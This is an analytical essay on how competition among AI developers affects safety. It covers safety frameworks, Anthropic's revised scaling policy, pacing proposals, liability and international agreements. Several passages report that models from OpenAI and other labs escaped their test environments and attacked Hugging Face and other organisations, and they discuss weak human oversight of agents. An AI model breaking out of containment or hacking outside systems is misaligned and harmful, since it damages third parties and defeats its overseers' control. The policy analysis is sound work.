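By October 2025, thirteen developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of these developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparing the risk of their own models with that of rivals' models. A company that makes this comparison might relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

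OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states explicitly that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the situation has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the rival. Meta takes rivals into account less directly. It considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, so a rival's release could make Meta's model count as less dangerous even if the model itself has not changed.

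The reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. A careful developer's filters will not stop an attacker who can get the same help from a poorly protected model. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use a risky model. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot with 100 million users gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, and a better protected one with 500 million users gives it to one in 10 million. Together they endanger 150 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 600.

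OpenAI's conditions would rule out that change if the company estimated the harm correctly. But developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not settled whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It would know much less about a competitor's model, since developers keep some of their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up, since ten successive increases of 5% would raise the risk by 63%. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

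Companies have sometimes moved back towards stricter wording. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures would depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September, though it kept a provision for adjusting its security when comparable public models are less secure.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with goals for itself and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following on its own.

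Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

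Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Future models would also need some protection that no single company could provide. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, so it mainly feared the expense of future ones.

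Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The company also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. But it used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, and it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

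In the February version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the risk under control. Neither condition holds in a close race against careless rivals, where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

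The change may have made Anthropic more candid. Williams and Freund explain that when passing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has passed it. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. The disclosure fits their argument, though it doesn't prove that the old policy would have kept the company quiet.

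On November 18, just before Anthropic sold its shares, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build AI it considers dangerous and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced and explained the February decision in public, so "quietly" is a poor description. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, given what Anthropic told its investors about the conflict between competition and safety.

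The signatories want very different things. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon helped found the accelerationist movement. Some signatories lead AI companies. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic than of support for any particular remedy.

Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer can evidently hold back without a standing promise to do so. But the company had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could afford the delay better than most of its rivals. A developer can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and its staff can still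 use a model withheld from customers to build the next one.

### Warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case of a company putting a release date ahead of safety comes from a *New York Times* investigation, published in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and other organisations.

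The journalists saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every report about safety seriously but recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

Granting the employees' request would have delayed OpenAI's release somewhat. Judging by the company's later actions, the delay would have harmed it less than what followed. A developer that rushes may therefore be misjudging its own interests as well as neglecting other people's, particularly when the executives who set release dates don't have to investigate the failures.

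Employees may also hesitate to raise concerns. In October 2026, three dismissed OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

### Testing time and safety budgets

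The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months. One of them said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

Comparing days of testing with months exaggerates the decline somewhat. OpenAI now improves its models more often and in smaller steps, and to keep up it has built automated tests that can run thousands of trials in an afternoon. But these tests check for problems people have already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to find new ones.

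Frequent testing can also make each test less thorough. Anthropic originally promised a full assessment for every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Some questions take even longer to answer. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that stronger models are available by the time such studies end. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models will handle tasks about three times as long at the end of a six-month study as at the start.

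Reliable figures for safety budgets are scarce. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

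A company could keep a promise to use a fifth of its 2023 computing power for safety and still end up using only a small share of its total that way. If its computing power doubled every year, that fifth would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

Industry-wide percentages for safety spending are hard to trust unless whoever produced them explains how they counted. Companies seldom publish comparable figures, and they could reasonably disagree about what to include. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, could count as safety or capabilities work. METR never got to check how Anthropic divides its computing power. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

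*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, including their rules about who is responsible for safety. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. A company might do more than its framework promises, but staff will find it harder to delay a release if nobody has clear authority to do so.

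Developers under similar commercial pressure differ widely on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and OpenAI came first for assessing risk because it had broadened its tests and worked with more outside groups. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its grades rest on reviewers' judgement. Still, such large differences suggest that managers have considerable freedom to spend more on safety than the market requires.

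The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Like xAI and Mistral, they now seek defence work. Competition for contracts is a likely cause, though government pressure and changing views about national security could have had the same effect.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). If the market punishes unsafe developers, these companies should have lost customers or found it harder to raise money.

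There is little sign that customers left after the incidents. In August, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI told shareholders that its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That was about three times its 2025 revenue. Much of that growth must have come before the public knew about the attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how customers reacted. Anthropic's sales grew more slowly over the summer, but the causes Mowshowitz suggested were unrelated to the incidents.

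Investors didn't seem discouraged either. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That would be 64% more than its valuation in March, though it was only a target. Share prices are a poor test of investors' reactions because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded during the summer, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

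The incidents are also an imperfect test of whether buyers care about safety. All four companies had similar failures, so a worried customer could not switch to a leading developer with a clean record. Most of the victims were also outsiders. An OpenAI customer whose own data were safe had no financial reason to leave over the company's models attacking somebody else, as the externality argument predicts.

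Release plans changed much more than sales did. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company classed as critical. By the end of September, it had paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". These were sacrifices, although cancelling one version is a smaller sacrifice if its replacement follows soon.

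OpenAI's safety framework probably explains the August decision better than market pressure does, because it calls for stronger safeguards during development when a model has a critical capability. Fear of new laws and lawsuits may also have contributed. The companies had other reasons to act even if few customers complained.

The effect of competition on safety budgets is unclear. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Both accounts agree that specialists in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. TNW acknowledges that this could put safety experts closer to the engineers building the models, but it leaves no single team with a view of every danger. The reorganisation does not establish whether total safety spending changed.

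At least one change seemed to have the opposite effect. In September, the American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it appeared to be putting performance and profit first by making changes that could hamper future investigations of this kind. He has an interest in the issue because he supports a bill for compulsory audits.

Investors' expectations make a long slowdown difficult. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on their share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who still gives talks to current employees, told Mills that staff constantly ask themselves whether they should stop.

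### When safety pays

Williams and colleagues list several advantages for a developer known to be careful: customers and partners may trust it more, skilled people may prefer to work there, it may be ready for new laws before its rivals, and its reputation may suffer less after an accident. Its managers can therefore defend some safety spending to shareholders on commercial grounds.

Business customers have the strongest reason to care about safety, because they pay for many of the mistakes their agents make. Anthropic has sold itself as the safety-minded developer, and its share of business spending on AI models has grown a lot. Its reputation for safety may have helped, but its models were also popular with programmers, and nobody has separated the two effects. Even its critics think the reputation is valuable, since they accuse the company of using it to attract investors and staff. However,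 a developer can profit from seeming safe even if it neglects the safety work that customers can't see.

Microsoft appears to expect demand for AI that people can control. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could finish it only by getting around the rules. These requirements could reduce Microsoft's sales to customers who mainly want the job done. It is too early to tell whether the company will accept lower sales, because it had not yet used the draft in training and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

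Airlines have a much longer record of competing while becoming safer. Passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, and about a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024). In 1978, the United States let its airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Competition became much fiercer, and many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance, but the accident rate kept falling.

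Financial pressure may still have made airlines somewhat less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman calculated in 1988 that a serious accident reduced an airline's stock market value by only about 1% on average, a loss far smaller than the harm the accident caused.

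Airlines had incentives that AI developers lack. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and is widely reported, and independent investigators publish the cause. Deregulation covered fares and routes but left the safety rules in place, so an airline could not legally skip inspections to undercut its rivals. The airline record shows that safety can improve despite fierce competition when all companies must follow the same rules, but it is much weaker evidence about companies that largely write their own safety rules.

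Competition has compromised safety even in aviation when checks were weak. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus aircraft, and two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee blamed competitive pressure, which had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had left too much safety certification to Boeing's employees.

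## What could change the incentives

Governments and companies could change developers' incentives by making fast development more expensive, letting rivals see more of each other's work, making developers pay for more of the harm they cause, or shrinking the reward for finishing first. Most proposals from 2026 take one of the first two approaches and focus on how fast developers build more capable AI. Far fewer would limit what AI may do without a person's approval.

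### Slowing one developer or all of them

Gan's model of three racing developers compares one company's restraint with a common rule. If all three put half of their computing power into capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls as follows when one or all of them accept a limit:

| Limit on capability research | One developer accepts it | All three accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing power | 68% | 52% |
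| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In this model, a single careful developer achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would, which is close to a proportional share for one company in three. But acting alone greatly reduces that company's chance of winning the commercial prize. By Gan's formulas, its chance would fall from 33% to about 19% if it alone cut its research to 10%, and to about 1% if it cut to 0.06%.

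Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, because even if all three developers promised to keep to the lowest limit, each could improve its odds by speeding up again.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

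1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord imposes no penalties or legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu.

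The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Each developer still gains as much from going faster. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, so Gan tests a generous case in which every developer raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because safety research makes going faster less dangerous and the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

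In that test, safety and capability research together use all the computing power and leave none for customers. No real company could do this. The model allows it because it leaves out developers' revenue from customers, so it probably exaggerates how far developers would undo the benefit of extra safety work. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work, so an auditor who stopped one dangerous training run could be worth more than it implies.

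The percentages depend on Gan's scenario inputs, including the assumed 75% risk. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, so the advantage of limiting everyone's speed is more reliable than any single figure.

### Waiting periods and caps on research

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since the summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

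The essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for the United States. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block dangerous training, internal use or releases. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

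Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed a large training run by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such waits would buy if they applied to every improved model:

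| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The second delay is longer because developers would have to wait again after each improvement. By contrast, delaying one training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low.

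Even the longer wait would therefore gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for, unless a regulator extended it. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which also supplied Gan's main inputs, so the two sets of results are not independent.

A California bill would combine a waiting period with something close to Gan's common rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cap the share of computing power a very large developer could use for frontier research. For a set time, it would also bar the developer from using a new model to automate that research, but the developer could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. Both limits would start in April 2027. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

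A cap on the share of computing power a company can use for research weakens as the company's total computing power grows. If that total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company whose research share is halved will be back to its original amount of research computing after six months. Legislators would need to keep tightening the cap, or limit the amount of computing power instead of the share.

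### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The July letter in which AI company employees asked for government help with pacing had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that independent parties would verify. Its signatories said the agreement should not replace government action, but that AI might move too fast for legislation alone.

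Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September call to slow frontier development. Politicians' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The November proposals then got a cold reception outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

American antitrust law makes an agreement to slow down risky, because competitors that jointly limit what they develop may be depriving customers of better products. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver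 to allow safety talks, but Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Gan suggests that officials could treat standards for safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output. The two categories overlap somewhat, since limiting research also limits the quality of future products.

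Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private deal. American courts have also generally protected competitors that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt other businesses.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Sacks called the September proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. Chinese analysts made a similar charge in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, argued that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term lead into a lasting barrier. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that large companies can afford audits and tests more easily than newcomers can. The Chinese state-owned newspaper pointed out that Anthropic was still signing huge contracts for computing power and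 preparing to sell shares.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on terms set by the company that is winning.

The charge has some merit. If a rule slows every developer equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A cap on the share of computing power used for research would still let the company with the most chips do the most research. The export controls Amodei supports would also hold back Chinese competitors.

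The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Its 14-day wait doesn't protect the company from rivals, since they don't have to copy it, but the wait is short enough that the company loses little by it. Whether a rule would burden newcomers depends on how legislators write it. SB 27 covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a very large model, so most start-ups would be exempt.

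A speed limit could also work even if the companies supporting it had selfish motives. Catalytic converters reduced pollution from cars whether or not the companies that sold them lobbied for the rules. The better safeguard against capture is to have someone other than the leading companies set the limit and decide when to lift it. Amodei proposes giving a qualified government agency the power to lengthen the waiting period. Lifland expects decisions about blocking models to be contentious, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but still prefers this arrangement to trusting the companies.

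### What rivals can see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes restrain each other without a law, because each expects the other to try to close any lead. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops as fast as it can, while the leader at some point stops and waits for its rival or for safety knowledge to catch up, so the leader's advantage shrinks.

Three conditions make such restraint easier to sustain:

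- The danger from racing is higher, so both firms have more to lose.
- Safety knowledge advances faster, which makes the safe pace less of a sacrifice.
- The firms are more patient, so they care more about profits they will earn much later.

Public money for safety research could make each system safer and reduce what a company gives up when it slows down. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI. Financial trouble could also make the patience condition harder to meet, since a company struggling to pay for computing power has to care more about next quarter's sales.

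The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more secrecy weakens this kind of restraint. Suppose safety knowledge advances at 60% of two firms' top speed, and both firms have slowed to match it. A firm that secretly returns to top speed gains 0.4 months of full-speed progress on its rival every month. It can build a lead of 2.4 months if its new systems stay hidden for six months, but only 0.4 months if they stay hidden for one.

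A pause in releases can backfire. If a company keeps new models in-house for longer, the public faces less immediate risk from them, but rivals know less about how far ahead the company is.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the hidden period. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. They can reassure rivals only if they are allowed to report what they learn about how fast a company is moving. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard this is, because before publication the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

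Complete openness would go much further. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, no developer could get ahead, and all would share the danger from each new finding. Gan calculates that they would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But any private research or delay in publishing would revive the race. Foreign competitors could read the findings too. Gan's model also leaves out deliberate misuse, which would become easier if companies published how to build dangerous systems.

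### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Liability raises C in Carlsmith's formula, the harm that decision-makers count as their own loss. In the earlier invented example, deployment was worth 7.2 to a company that ignored 250 worth of possible harm to outsiders. With a 5% chance of failure, deployment would stop being worthwhile if courts would make the company pay at least 144 of that 250, because 7.2 − 0.05 × 144 = 0.

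A company can't pay more than it owns. If it could pay outsiders only 100 before going bankrupt, deployment would still be worth 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 to it, however large the award. Liability therefore deters moderate harms much better than catastrophes. It also requires victims to show what caused the harm, which can be hard when several companies' agents have acted on the same system.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but neither thinks liability is enough without regulation. A standard of reasonable care is also hard to apply to a new technology. A careful company may still cause a disaster, and if the whole industry is careless, a court may have little to judge any one company against.

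The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the bankruptcy problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken, so the company would pay while it still existed. But it is hard to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and judges' and juries' estimates could differ enormously.

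Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check developers' work. The American nuclear power industry is a partial precedent. Its companies must carry private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has reason to care about the others' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident the industry set up an organisation to inspect its members' plants.

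A similar pool for AI would make developers bear some of the cost of their rivals' failures. But insurers have few past accidents from which to set premiums, and there are few large developers to share the bill. American law caps what nuclear companies owe. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one AI disaster, so AI insurance would probably need a cap too, leaving the public to bear the largest losses.

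### A smaller prize

Developers would also race less if being first mattered less. In Gan's model, when a head start has half the effect on a developer's chance of winning, racing developers cut capability research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Reducing the winner's prize from half to a quarter of what is at stake has almost the same effect.

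Governments could reduce the advantage of a head start by making it easier for customers to switch between developers. They could also tax the winner's extraordinary profits, or companies could promise in advance to give some of those profits away. In Gan's model, a tax has to fall more heavily on the gain from winning than on other profits to slow the race. A tax that takes the same share of all profits would not slow it, because it shrinks the prize and the rest of the company's value in the same proportion.

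Companies also have to believe that a future government will collect the tax. Even then, the tax wouldn't reduce the military advantage or prestige of being first.

### Fewer competitors, fewer chips or a public developer

In Gan's model, having two developers instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, about as much as a fivefold increase in safety research would. A single developer would choose the common rule's pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers can sometimes help. But a monopoly could charge customers more and would concentrate a great deal of power in one company, which might be careless for reasons other than competition. Mergers in one country would also not remove competition from developers abroad.

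Limits on total computing power would slow everyone down. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they make AGI safer only in crowded markets and can make it more dangerous where few firms compete. Nobody has measured whether today's industry is crowded enough for such limits to make AGI safer. A cap on capability research alone is less likely to make AGI more dangerous, because it gives companies no reason to take chips away from safety work.

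A cautious public developer could lower the risk of catastrophe by winning the race. But it would also be one more competitor, and private companies might cut safety work to beat it. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A public developer with a 10% risk then enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the companies don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 30%. If competition raises the companies' risk to 55%, the overall risk goes back up to 40%.

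The public developer would also have to stay cautious after a change of government. A government programme created mainly to beat China might take more risks than a private company.

### Agreements between states

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much one country can do alone. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

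In the stag hunt between two states, each side needs to be confident that the other is holding back, and verification can provide that confidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips keep occasional records of the model they are training, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips against the owner's account. Large training runs would be easier to catch because they need many chips. If a secret run used 5% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

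Sampling covers only the chips a country has declared, so inspectors would also have to track chip sales and look for hidden data centres. They would need to protect military and commercial secrets. As developers find ways to train capable models with fewer chips, cheating would become easier to hide.

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so both leading AI powers would remain free to race even if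 every signatory kept its word.

Two weeks later, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he can't compel any country to take part.

The United States and China have taken a smaller step together, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for this move. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development in either country, but it could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Further cooperation will be harder while Washington combines it with export controls. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, China's Foreign Ministry warned that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

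### Limits on what AI may do

Most of these measures would not restrict AI's direct access to the world. A smaller reward, fewer developers or a cap on research could delay the next model, but companies could still let existing models spend money or run machinery.

A few measures affect both the push for more capable AI and the decision to give it access. Under the White House accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That covers escapes like the one at Hugging Face, but not access that a customer grants on purpose. A waiting period is partly a limit on access, because it keeps a finished model from helping to build its successor. Liability applies to businesses that use AI as well as to developers. In the earlier example, a user who had to pay for other people's losses would keep checking the AI's work until errors fell below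 0.4% of tasks, instead of stopping at 2%.

Governments can also regulate access directly, as California does with permits for driverless cars. The advantage over limits on training is that a country can apply such rules to everyone who uses AI within its borders, wherever the developer trained the model, so local competitors all face the same requirements. A country can do this without a treaty, unless the users are armies or the harm crosses borders. However, a factory could still lose business to foreign competitors that automate with fewer safeguards.

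A rule requiring a person to approve every action would often achieve little, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Regulators could require safeguards that don't depend on constant attention, such as spending limits, a separate system that blocks dangerous settings, and human review of plans before an agent starts work.
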